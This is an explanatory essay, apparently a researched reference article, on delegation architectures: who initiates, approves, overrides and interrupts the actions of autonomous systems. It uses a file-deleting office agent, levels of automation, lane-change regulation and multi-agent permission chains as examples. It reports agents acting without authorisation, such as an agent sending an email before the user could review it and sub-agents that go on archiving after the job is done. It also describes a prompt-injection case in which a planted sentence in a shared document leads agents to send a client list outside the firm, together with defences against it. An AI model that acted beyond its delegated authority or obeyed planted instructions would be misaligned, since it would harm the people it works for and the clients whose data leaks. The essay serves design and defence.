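# Delegation architecture: who starts, confirms, overrides and stops the actions of an autonomous system

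## What is a delegation architecture?

A delegation architecture is the rules and mechanisms that divide authority over actions between people and an autonomous system. An autonomous system here means any machine or program that can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step, such as one that flies an aircraft or organises a company's files. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the system acts, and the operator is the person who supervises it while it runs. One person may fill both roles, as in a small office, or several ranks may separate them, as in an army.

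The answers to five questions describe a delegation architecture. Who starts an action? Does the system need explicit approval, or does it proceed unless someone objects? Who can overrule whom, and when? How much does the operator know when deciding? Can anyone delay the action, or stop it once it has begun? Even if a designer changes only one of the answers, control over the outcome may pass to someone else.

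### One request to delete old files

Suppose a small design firm uses a software agent to look after its shared drive. The firm is the principal and its office manager is the operator. She asks the agent to find old material, and it proposes deleting 4,000 files that nobody has opened for two years. It gives her a list with each file's name, owner, size and date of last use. The manager controls which files the firm loses. She can strike files off the list, and the agent deletes nothing until she approves. Deletion then takes about an hour, and a stop button can halt it at any point.

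Now suppose the agent raises the question of deletion whenever the drive is 90 per cent full. An action's initiation is the event that starts it, together with the party that causes that event. Here initiation depends on a threshold instead of the manager. She can still refuse, but she no longer chooses when the request comes, and it may arrive in the middle of payroll. Whoever set the threshold decides when the firm considers deletion.

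Now suppose the first arrangement changes in only one way, so that the agent no longer needs a yes. It announces on Friday morning that it will delete the files at six o'clock unless the manager objects. The original arrangement followed a consent rule, under which the agent acts only after an explicit yes. This one follows an exception rule, under which the agent acts unless someone objects. The hours until six are the veto window, the time during which an objection will prevent the announced action. If the manager is at her desk all day, the two rules may well lead to the same result. If she is ill and doesn't answer, the files are deleted only under the exception rule. Whether a system proceeds, holds or moves to a safe state when nobody answers is called its default on silence.

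An override replaces or cancels another party's decision, and it can either force an action or block one. Suppose the manager must still approve each deletion, but the firm's IT contractor has set the agent to delete files anyway once the drive is 98 per cent full. The manager can then authorise a deletion, but her refusal only postpones it until the drive reaches that level. Alternatively, the contractor may have barred the agent from deleting anything that a lawyer has marked for preservation, whatever the manager orders. In both cases the contractor's setting overrides the manager's decision, even if the contractor is away from the office that day.

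Control can also shift without any change in rights. Suppose the agent replaces its list with one line, "Delete 4,000 old files (38 GB)?", and the manager has no way of knowing that sixty of the files are signed contracts. She can still refuse, but she has almost no basis for refusing. In practice, the agent decides which files are deleted. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. The gap between them depends heavily on information completeness, which is how much of the relevant information reaches the operator in usable form before she must decide.

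In the last case, the manager has the list again but no stop button. She reads the list and approves the action, and ten minutes later a colleague calls to ask about a folder on it. An interrupt, which stops an action that has already begun, would still save about 3,300 of the 4,000 files. Without one, she can't stop the action after approving it.

### Ten levels, four stages and three loops

Engineers had a vocabulary for parts of this long before anyone wrote software agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, 2011), and levels of automation offered some of the benefit without them. Most people in the field still cite Sheridan and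 Verplank's ten levels.

In the condensed version that later writers usually reprint, the person does everything unaided at level 1. The machine offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

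Levels 5 and 6 are the consent rule and the exception rule. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also call them management by consent and management by exception. The ladder's subject changes as the levels rise. The lower levels concern who works out the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterwards. A system that always reports what it has done and one that reports only on request can therefore sit on different levels, although neither gives anyone a chance to object.

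The original was much more detailed than the list. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for what the human and the computer do, and arrows between them. It distinguished requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", on the scale of one deletion. Later researchers applied it to whole missions and teams, and Sheridan remarked with some surprise that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

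Even the full table had two holes that matter for delegation. Only the human could request options, so the scheme presupposed that a person starts the activity. And at level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet Johnson and colleagues found no function for stopping anywhere in the row. (The condensed list, oddly, turned plenty of time into a restricted time.)

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a second refinement in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The file agent, for example, scans the drive and works out which files look stale without help, the manager chooses which to delete, and the agent deletes them. Four separate levels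 describe this arrangement much better than one. They still leave out a great deal, because a position on a scale from manual to automatic doesn't specify how long the veto window lasts or whether deletion can stop halfway.

The third vocabulary, which most people meet first, describes a human as in, on or out of the loop. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO about fleets of uncrewed naval boats, defines these labels by how engaged the operator must be. A person in the loop takes an active part in every step of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A person on the loop need only monitor or supervise, and can intervene. When the person is out of the loop, the system operates autonomously.

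### Why one label is too coarse

Van Tuijn and colleagues attach these labels to an eight-level scale that they adapted from NASA. They label levels 5, 6 and 7 "on the loop". At level 5 the operator has a limited time to veto an option before the system executes it, but at levels 6 and 7 the operator can intervene only after execution has begun. The difference may be trivial when a boat changes course, since it can change back, but intervening after a shot has been fired or a file erased may have no effect.

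The boundary with "in the loop" is also unclear. At level 4 the system proposes a task for the human to select, but if the human selects nothing within a set time, the system goes ahead with its own proposal. This is an exception rule, and as at level 5, the system acts if the human does not respond. Van Tuijn and colleagues nevertheless place the level 4 operator in the loop. One of their interface designs, listed under human-approved execution, also lets the system act after either an explicit approval or the end of a visible countdown. The system can therefore act while the operator is away from the screen and has not approved anything in the ordinary sense.

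The labels were meant to help designers, engineers and commanders talk to each other, and they probably do help in a first conversation. Problems arise when a label is used in place of a description. For example, two different versions of the file agent both scan, analyse, choose and delete by themselves, announce each deletion beforehand, and go ahead if the manager doesn't respond. Both would count as "on the loop", both are at level 6 of the ten, and their profiles across the four stages are identical.

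The first version gives three working days' notice and supplies the full list, sorted by owner, with contracts and invoices at the top. It then deletes in batches of a hundred and checks for a stop command after each batch. Reviewing all 4,000 entries at five seconds each takes about five and a half hours, which is tedious but possible in three days. If the manager notices a mistake late, she loses only the batches already deleted.

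The second version shows a notice for sixty seconds, with the number of files and a cancel button. If the manager doesn't cancel, it then sends a single command to the storage provider, and nothing she does afterwards has any effect. She could check a dozen files in sixty seconds, but the notice doesn't list any. She can veto the deletion, but it is hard to see what she could base a veto on, apart from a general unease about deleting things.

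The properties also depend on one another. In the second version, extending the notice to three days would still leave the manager with nothing to read unless the list were added, and she would not have time to read the list if the notice stayed at sixty seconds. Johnson and colleagues make a related point against treating levels as a ranking at all. If the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is not obvious which of the two holds the power, even though fetching options seems a humbler job than choosing among them.

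The same difficulty arises in debates about weapons, where the stakes are higher. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the third level, a program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack. At the fourth, the program selects and attacks targets while a human supervisor can override its choices and abort. They argue that no single level suits every weapon. They suggest that supervision with a veto may be acceptable for a system that shoots down rockets aimed at an occupied site, but that a weapon searching for targets of opportunity among civilians calls for much tighter control. They propose a strict default with negotiated exceptions based on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how predictably it behaves.

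That is a proposal about what the law should require, so it cannot establish how well any level works. It is still relevant to describing a delegation architecture because it shows what the five levels leave unspecified. They do not guarantee that operators receive enough understandable information about what the machine is doing and why, so Amoroso and Tamburrini had to add that as a separate requirement. The fourth level also does not specify how many seconds the supervisor has to abort.

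### Miller's case for delegation

The idea of treating delegation as an architecture goes back to Christopher Miller, a researcher at the American firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, who presented an early version at a 2003 NATO workshop on uninhabited military vehicles. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller starts by observing that people have controlled other autonomous agents, namely other people, for thousands of years. A supervisor who delegates sets the agenda, loosely or in detail, and leaves the subordinate some authority over how to carry it out.

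For this to work, he argues, the supervisor must keep overall responsibility and know what the subordinate can and cannot do. The subordinate must be competent in the field, and the two need a shared language for tasks and goals. Miller distinguished five kinds of instruction, from naming a goal to setting a general policy. Delegating then defines "a window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act. A wider window saves the supervisor more work.

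Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, turned this into a scheme with three dimensions. Someone who can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday" delegates a more abstract task than someone who must also specify the booking site and the hire car. An assistant who simply hands over the tickets has more authority than one who needs approval for each leg of the trip. An assistant who may spend 5,000 dollars controls more resources than one who must ask before spending more than 100. In this scheme, a person delegates a task and some resources, each with its own degree of authority. Miller argued that Sheridan's levels describe only the authority, not what the machine is doing.

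Miller replaced the ten levels with seven kinds of authority. A subordinate with full authority decides and acts without reporting. With "inform" authority, it must report but nobody can overrule it. With "override" authority, it proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, and with "approval" authority, it submits a plan and waits for the supervisor to approve it. With "recommend" authority, it proposes a course of action and leaves the decision to the supervisor, and with "monitor" authority, it can only comment on the supervisor's own plans. The seventh kind is no authority. Miller deliberately left open whether the human or the machine is the supervisor.

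The scheme's most useful feature is that authority can vary within one job. An uncrewed aircraft on a reconnaissance flight might need approval to take off, have full authority over its route to the target, and only be allowed to recommend how to photograph it. It might use its own company's aircraft freely but need permission to use the battalion's. Similarly, the firm could let the agent compress files on the shared drive at will, move them to an archive subject to override, and delete them only with approval. The firm then has no good way to describe the agent's overall autonomy, and doesn't need one.

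Miller's scheme covers the consent rule and override well, but the other questions only thinly. The supervisor normally starts actions by delegating them. The scheme treats information mainly as a duty to report. Miller mentions the veto window only in a parenthesis, where he allows that the two sides might agree on a lag for objections and warns that a human intervention could come too late or destabilise the system. He left the supervisor to manage that problem. The evidence was also slight at this stage, because the systems in *Delegation Architectures* were proofs of concept and Miller acknowledged that rigorous tests with human operators had yet to come. He also conceded that delegation can create more work than it saves.

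The five questions share no founding text, and their literatures are largely separate. Human factors researchers have studied consent, exception and the habits of people who supervise machines. Economists have modelled who takes the initiative and who actually decides. Lawyers have argued about the right to overrule an automated decision, and AI agent researchers have argued about how to keep a running system interruptible. Researchers in one field can easily take the answers to the other questions for granted, as happened with initiation in the 1978 table.

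Authority can differ from one task to the next, so it makes sense to describe a delegation architecture one kind of action at a time. The file agent needs one set of answers for archiving and another for deleting, and five rows are enough for each set.

| Question | What to record | Answer for this action |
|---|---|---|
| Who initiates the action? | The person, event or threshold that starts it, and who chose that trigger | |
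| Does it need a yes, or only the absence of a no? | Consent rule or exception rule; length of the veto window; default on silence | |
| Who can override whom, and when? | Each party able to replace or cancel a decision, and the conditions | |
| How complete is the operator's information? | What reaches the operator, in what form, and how long before the decision | |
| Can anyone delay or interrupt it? | Who can postpone or stop it, how fast the stop takes effect, and what is lost by then | |

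## Who starts the action?

The person behind an action may be only distantly connected to the event that starts it. The file agent's actions commonly start in one of four ways. The office manager may order a specific act ("Delete the folder Projects/2019"), choosing both the act and its timing. She may instead set a goal, such as 30 GB of free space by Friday, and let the agent choose the files. A rule may trigger deletion when the drive passes 90 per cent full. Or the agent may conclude, without a request or a rule, that the firm would be better off without some old files, and start deleting them.

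Setting a goal delegates the choice of acts, while setting a trigger delegates the timing. An agent that acts on its own judgement controls both and also decides whether to act at all. The choice of acts can matter more than the timing, and some military definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who selects the target. A trigger can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. If the firm moves from a 1 TB drive to a 10 TB drive and nobody revisits the rule, the agent will propose deletions while 1 TB is still free.

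### Miller's five types of delegation

In practice, people often give a subordinate instructions that are part order and part goal. Miller set out what the subordinate must do for each of his five kinds of instruction.

| Type | Example for the file agent | What the subordinate must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Have 30 GB free by Friday" | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
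| Plan | "List files unopened for two years, archive them, then delete the originals" | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Constraint | "Don't touch the contracts" | Avoid the forbidden act or state, and report if that is impossible |
| Stipulation | "Keep a copy of every final drawing" | Bring about the required act or state, and report if that is impossible |
| Policy | "Client work matters more than space, and old video matters least" | Make the choices that score best under the policy |

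An agent given a plan has done its job if it follows the steps, even if they free only 5 GB. An agent given a goal has to achieve the result by any means available, so sensible managers rarely set a goal without constraints.

In Miller's prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator picks a type of mission, such as "Airfield Denial", and must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planning software has the basic stages of such a mission built in (flying in, attacking and flying out) and can fill in the rest. In extreme cases, these five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The operator can also specify the formation, the waypoints and each aircraft's tasks. A person starts the mission either way, but when the operator makes only five selections, the software determines most of what the aircraft do.

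Policies can put the most distance between a person's instruction and the system's action. A supervisor writes a policy in advance, for circumstances that nobody can list, and the system scores possible outcomes against it. Miller's team used this method to allocate communications bandwidth on a battlefield. His table attaches no duty to report failure to a policy, presumably because there is no point at which a policy has clearly failed. An agent under a policy can nearly always find something to improve. Its actions may look spontaneous to the manager, even though she, or whoever wrote the policy, started them months earlier.

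### Lane changes

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers vehicle systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, under which countries agree common vehicle rules. The Regulation's introduction separates manoeuvres that the driver initiates, those the driver confirms and those the system initiates. On a motorway, for example, the driver might signal for a lane change, agree to one the car has proposed, or find the car changing lanes by itself.

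Manufacturers must design the system to follow national traffic rules when it initiates a manoeuvre. When the driver initiates one, the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. The driver remains responsible in both cases. UNECE acknowledges that driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres may not fully comply with traffic rules, because the rules differ so much between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

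The Regulation's definition of a manoeuvre addresses how much one act of initiation covers, a question that also arises for software agents. A manoeuvre is a change of path that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Several changes in quick succession count as one manoeuvre if they serve a single tactical goal, such as getting through a junction, but widely separated manoeuvres along a navigation route count separately. On that reading, a driver who enters a destination has not initiated every lane change on the way. Likewise, a request for a software agent to tidy a storage drive might cover this afternoon's batch of deletions but not another batch next month.

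The rules on system-initiated manoeuvres are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a first series of amendments as adopted. These amendments provide for system-initiated manoeuvres and for skipping some requests to put hands on the wheel. The World Forum, the UN body that votes on these rules, adopted a 2025 proposal to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the references could be misread because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. The two decisions presumably concern different versions of the Regulation.

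In 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted a draft second series. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed its stricter driver monitoring but feared that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A further proposal, dated 14 April (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would again revise the paragraphs on manoeuvre initiation, and GRVA was scheduled to review it in May. Norway's concern is understandable, because drivers remain responsible for all of the car's manoeuvres even as they start fewer of them.

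### When is it worth acting unasked?

A designer who lets a system start actions has to decide how sure the system must be that the user wants an action before starting it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives this threshold from elementary decision theory.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants the act. There are four possible outcomes, because the system acts or stays idle and the user either wanted the act or didn't. Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected value of acting is

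*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

and the expected value of doing nothing is

*p* × *u*(idle, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(idle, unwanted).

Now let *b* be the benefit of acting over staying idle when the user wants the act, and *c* the loss from acting when the user doesn't. Acting is better whenever *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. The two sides are equal at the threshold

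*p*\* = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose an action is worth 10 if the user wants it and −30 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system should not act if the probability that the user wants the action is below 30/40, or 0.75. At that probability, the system is right three times for each time it is wrong, so three gains of 10 offset one loss of 30.

The system could also ask first. Suppose a question takes time and attention worth 1 to the user, who always answers correctly. If the user wants the action, the system then acts, for a total of 9. If not, the total is −1. Asking is therefore worth 10*p* − 1 on average, and acting at once is worth 40*p* − 30.

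| Probability that the user wants it | Do nothing | Ask first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −28 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 8.9 | 9.6 |

The agent should ask when the probability that the action is wanted is between 0.10 and about 0.97. Below that range it should do nothing, and above it, it should act without asking. These two thresholds replace the single threshold at 0.75. If *q* is the burden of a question, they are *q*/*b* and 1 − *q*/*c*. A more harmful mistake raises the upper threshold. If the harm of an unwanted deletion is 300, for example, the agent should be about 99.7 per cent sure before it skips the question. A more annoying question brings the two thresholds closer together. When *q* is 7.5, they meet at 0.75 and asking is never the best choice.

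These figures depend on people answering questions carefully, which they may not do. If users mistakenly approved one in ten unwanted actions, asking would be better than doing nothing only above about 0.31.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built LookOut, a program that monitored a user's email in Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. When it couldn't work out the day and time, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing. If the user didn't answer its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the estimated probability was higher.

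The thresholds could shift with circumstances. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold rises. It falls when the screen is large, because a stray window covers less of the user's work, and when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help matters more. LookOut also delayed its offers according to the length of the message, after Horvitz's team timed how long several users read before turning to the calendar.

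The paper's only measurements of users are the timing data, and it doesn't test whether the thresholds left anyone better off. The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the probabilities and utilities put into it. A system that reports a probability of 0.98 but is right only 90 per cent of the time will act at once, for an average utility of 6, when asking first would have given 8. The utilities are the user's, so harm to anyone else counts only if somebody includes it. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves, but for those who kept the defaults, the designers decided when the program should act unasked.

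### What users object to

There is little direct evidence on how people react when a system takes the first step. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) summarises a study by Adam and colleagues that compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the technology. According to this summary, the findings suggest that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves. When the system starts it, this can provoke reactance, the urge to push back against a perceived threat to one's freedom. These results concern people's feelings and don't show that the work itself is worse.

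Pochampally and colleagues studied how twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. In individual sessions of 25 to 30 minutes, they gave it five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing three internship offers, planning two days of work, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on trust, success and several other measures, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

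Students trusted the agent least with the email, where trust averaged 3.10, against 3.80 to 3.95 on the other four tasks. They also had the strongest wish to approve that action first, averaging 4.65 against 2.40 to 2.85 elsewhere. Checking the assignment had the highest stakes but scored much like the easy tasks, probably because the agent only named a file and the student could still check it. All twenty students objected that the email had gone out without a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, in which users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it went ahead without their authorisation. A milder version appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

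One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The order and the objection are compatible because the email had not been written when the student gave the order. An order to send an unwritten email is closer to a goal, because the agent still has to choose nearly all of what the professor will read.

The students started every task themselves, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to an agent that acted unasked. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against 4.30 or more for the other tasks, so some of the distrust may reflect weaker work. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the assignment check in several ways, including whether anyone could undo the action and whether an outsider would see it. The sample was also narrow, with only twenty computer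 science students working with mock documents. Still, the difference of almost two points in the wish for approval is large, and suggests that people want a say over the final, irreversible step even when they requested the whole task.

### When one agent instructs another

Tracing who started an action becomes harder when an agent passes parts of a request to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes five layers of authority: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, a coordinating agent, its sub-agents, and the tools or services that carry out the action. Several rounds of planning, documents that the agents have read, and instructions that a model has written may come between the user's request and the action.

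Suppose the manager asks for 30 GB of space. A coordinating agent looks through the drive and tells a second agent, the sorter, "Archive everything in Projects/2022." If this message arrives through the channel that normally carries a user's instructions, the sorter can't tell that the manager didn't write it. If both agents also log in with her account, the storage provider's records will show that she archived the folder, even though she only asked for space and the coordinating agent chose what to move.

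An attacker can exploit the same confusion by planting a sentence in a shared document telling any agent that reads it to send the client list to an outside address. The coordinator copies the sentence into its instructions, and the sorter treats it as the manager's wish. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues propose that the system check two separate histories each time an agent calls a tool, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the action came from. The planted sentence fails the second check even if every agent holds valid permissions.

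Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent should never impersonate a user. It should have its own identity and act only under a delegation that the system can trace. Many services now use OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The app receives a token whose scope doesn't change with circumstances, and an agent that passes work to another needs further tokens nested inside the first. Ibrahim and Li would treat a delegation more like a contract, with conditions, such as an expiry time, that the system checks when the agent acts.

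Forbidding agents to delegate may backfire, although it would be simpler. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, warns that agents that can't pass on a narrower permission end up sharing the full one. Under the draft's rule, a delegate may pass on at most the authority it holds, and the system must enforce this limit at every link in the delegation chain.

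### A chain in which authority can only narrow

Suppose a manager instructs a coordinator, the coordinator instructs a sorter, and the sorter brings in a third agent, the archiver. At each link, the new agent gets only the authority that the link specifies and the previous agent also holds. The earlier of the two expiry times applies, and every exclusion carries over.

| Link | Authority specified | Authority that results |
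|---|---|---|
| Manager to coordinator | Read, archive and delete in Projects, except contracts, until Friday 6 pm | The same |
| Coordinator to sorter | Read and archive in Projects/2022 and Projects/2023, until Thursday 6 pm | The same, still without contracts |
| Sorter to archiver | Read, archive and delete in Projects/2022 and Finance/2022, until Sunday 6 pm | Read and archive in Projects/2022, still without contracts, until Thursday 6 pm |

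The sorter tried to give the archiver the right to delete, access to the finance folder and three extra days. The sorter had none of these itself, so the archiver received none. If the archiver tries to delete a file on Thursday morning, the storage provider should refuse, even though the manager and the coordinator could both delete the same file.

Revoking an agent's authority should also revoke any authority delegated through it. Suppose a client calls about an old project at noon on Wednesday, and the manager withdraws the coordinator's authority. The sorter and the archiver hold theirs only through the coordinator, so they should lose it too. They will if the storage provider checks the whole chain of delegation before each action. If it checks only the archiver's own token, which is genuine and hasn't expired, the archiving can continue for another thirty hours. Bucci and colleagues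 point out that even a full check can't remove the race between a withdrawal and a request already under way.

Expiry dates are a poor substitute for checking whether the job is done. If the agents have freed 30 GB by Tuesday evening, the sorter still has permission for two more days and might keep archiving. Bucci and colleagues call this *ghost execution*, because the credentials remain valid after they are no longer needed. Permissions specify what an agent may do, but normally not why. One remedy is to send the manager's original request down the chain with the permissions, so that each agent can check its instructions against that request.

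Narrowing has other limits. If the archiver has separate access to the finance folder from another job, it can combine the two grants, and no single grant shows its total authority. Surapani and colleagues list restricting such combined authority among the main unsolved problems. The manager may also not know that the archiver exists. The archiver stays within the bounds she set, but she never agreed to its involvement, so each grant needs to specify whether the agent may delegate further.

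The records also need protection against tampering. In one deployed system that Bucci and colleagues describe, the authorisation and the request carried separate signatures, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A single signature covering both fixed the flaw.

### Google DeepMind's "Intelligent AI Delegation"

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out the most ambitious plan for such chains. It describes large markets in which agents and people would advertise tasks, bid for them and pass parts of them to others. It calls for delegators to assess each candidate's current state, switch to another when circumstances change, keep the work open to audit and guard against failures that spread.

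Tomašev and colleagues worry about long delegation chains because of what management theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Today's models comply with more or less any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule. If agent A misreads the user slightly and instructs B, which instructs C, each agent may pass on the error without question. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. In Horvitz's terms, they want a wider band for asking, though they don't suggest where its limits should lie.

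Several of their other proposals would keep the user's authority attached to the work:

- A delegator would hand over a task only if someone can verify the result, and would split it into smaller pieces until that is possible.
- When B passes work to C, B would check C's work and sign a report on it, and A would check that B had done so properly.
- At a *liability firebreak*, an agent would either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.
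- If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel its permissions all along the chain.

They sketch *delegation capability tokens* for handling permissions. A token might grant read-only access to one project folder, and each agent could add restrictions before passing it on. This would encode the chain of narrowing permissions cryptographically. They also find gaps in the protocols agents already use. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, has no built-in way to limit a caller to part of what a tool can do. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no standard place to attach proof that a task was done properly.

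Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment or working implementation, and they call their protocol extensions "merely illustrative". It remains untested whether an agent deep in a chain can recognise that a harmless-looking instruction has drifted from the user's wishes. They acknowledge that if the agent stops too often, people may approve its requests without reading them. They also concede that agents could inflate a simple reputation score by accepting only easy tasks. The firebreak also raises a legal difficulty. Bucci and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an agent, only the person or institution behind it, so an agent's acceptance of liability means little unless a firm that can pay has agreed to cover it.

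Researchers have tested the permissions themselves more thoroughly. Ibrahim and Li prove that their scheme has certain formal properties and measure how much it slows down permission checks on large synthetic models. These results help show that a system can enforce delegation rules at a tolerable speed, but not that people will set sensible rules. Practice is well behind the designs. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which someone can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

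## Must someone say yes, or is it enough that nobody says no?

After the file agent proposes a deletion, the consent rule and the exception rule produce different results only if the office manager doesn't answer.

| What happens | Consent rule | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent announces the deletion | The request joins the manager's queue | The veto window opens |
| She says yes | Deletion starts | Deletion starts, at once or when the window closes |
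| She says no | The files stay | The files stay |
| She reads the list, has no objection and does nothing | The files stay | Deletion starts when the window closes |
| She never sees the notice | The files stay | Deletion starts when the window closes |

Under the consent rule, the agent's log shows who approved each deletion and when. If the firm uses the exception rule instead, the log doesn't show whether the manager read the whole list and had no objections or was away and never saw it. The firm can partly fix this by letting her record her approval before the objection window closes, which also lets the agent act sooner.

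### What an unanswered proposal costs

We can calculate when each rule is better. Let *b* be the share of the agent's proposals that are bad, *L* the loss from carrying out a bad one, and *M* the loss from failing to carry out a good one. Let *r* be the chance that the manager answers in time. Under the exception rule, deciding not to object after considering a proposal counts as an answer.

Suppose for now that her answers are equally good under both rules, so that the proposals she answers cost the firm the same average amount, *A*, either way. If she doesn't answer, the consent rule blocks the good proposals and the exception rule lets the bad ones through. The expected loss per proposal under the consent rule is

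*r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*) × *M*

and under the exception rule it is

*r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × *b* × *L*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *b*) × *M* − *b* × *L*].

The consent rule and the exception rule give different outcomes only when the manager doesn't answer, because the deletion then goes ahead under the exception rule but not under the consent rule. Suppose that the manager answers 60 per cent of the time, one proposed deletion in a hundred is bad, and leaving a good deletion undone causes a loss of 50. If a bad deletion causes a loss of 10,000, the exception rule's average advantage per proposal is 0.4 × (0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10,000), or −20.2, so the consent rule is better. If a bad deletion causes a loss of only 1,000, the advantage is 0.4 × (0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000), or 15.8, so the exception rule is better. The two rules break even when a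 bad deletion causes a loss of 4,950.

This applies Horvitz's threshold for acting unasked to the moment when the window closes. The agent should go ahead on silence only if the share of good proposals is above *L*/(*L* + *M*). That threshold is 0.995 when the loss from a bad deletion is 10,000 and 0.952 when it is 1,000. The agent's actual share is 0.99, so it should go ahead on silence in the second case but not the first.

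The manager's response rate affects how much the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is better. If she answered 95 per cent of the time, the consent rule's advantage in the costly case would shrink from 20.2 to about 2.5. A firm with attentive staff may therefore use the wrong rule for years without noticing, until an absence lowers the response rate.

The losses also depend on what happens after the deadline. If the manager can still approve the deletion on Monday, *M* is only the loss from a weekend's delay, which favours the consent rule. If the storage provider keeps deleted files for thirty days, *L* falls, which favours the exception rule. The relevant share of bad proposals is the share among those that nobody answers. These may well be worse than average, because a long list full of doubtful files takes longer to read. With *L* at 1,000, the consent rule does better once more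 than about 4.8 per cent of the unanswered proposals are bad.

### When the rule changes the answers

The weak point in comparing the two rules is the assumption that people answer equally well under both. A manager who must approve every action may stop reading and click yes. If she only has to object, she may use the time saved to study suspicious cases, or she may stop checking altogether.

Suppose she never refuses a good proposal. When she answers, she catches a share *k* of the bad ones, written *k*(consent) under one rule and *k*(exception) under the other. The difference between the rules then gains a second term:

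*r* × *b* × *L* × [*k*(exception) − *k*(consent)].

If a bad deletion costs 10,000, this term is 60 times the difference in catch rates. If the manager catches half of the bad proposals when she must approve every deletion, but nine in ten when she only has to object, the term adds 24 in favour of the exception rule. That outweighs the consent rule's lead of 20.2 and makes the exception rule better by 3.8. If a bad deletion costs 1,000, the term is at most 6 in either direction, so no difference in her checking could overturn the exception rule's lead of 15.8.

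The rule may also change how often she answers. Under the consent rule, an ignored request leaves the drive full, and colleagues soon complain. Suppose this raises her response rate to 0.9, while it stays at 0.6 under the exception rule, and her answers are always right. With *L* at 1,000, the expected loss per proposal is 4.95 under the consent rule and 4 under the exception rule, much closer than before.

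### Experiments with drones and pilots

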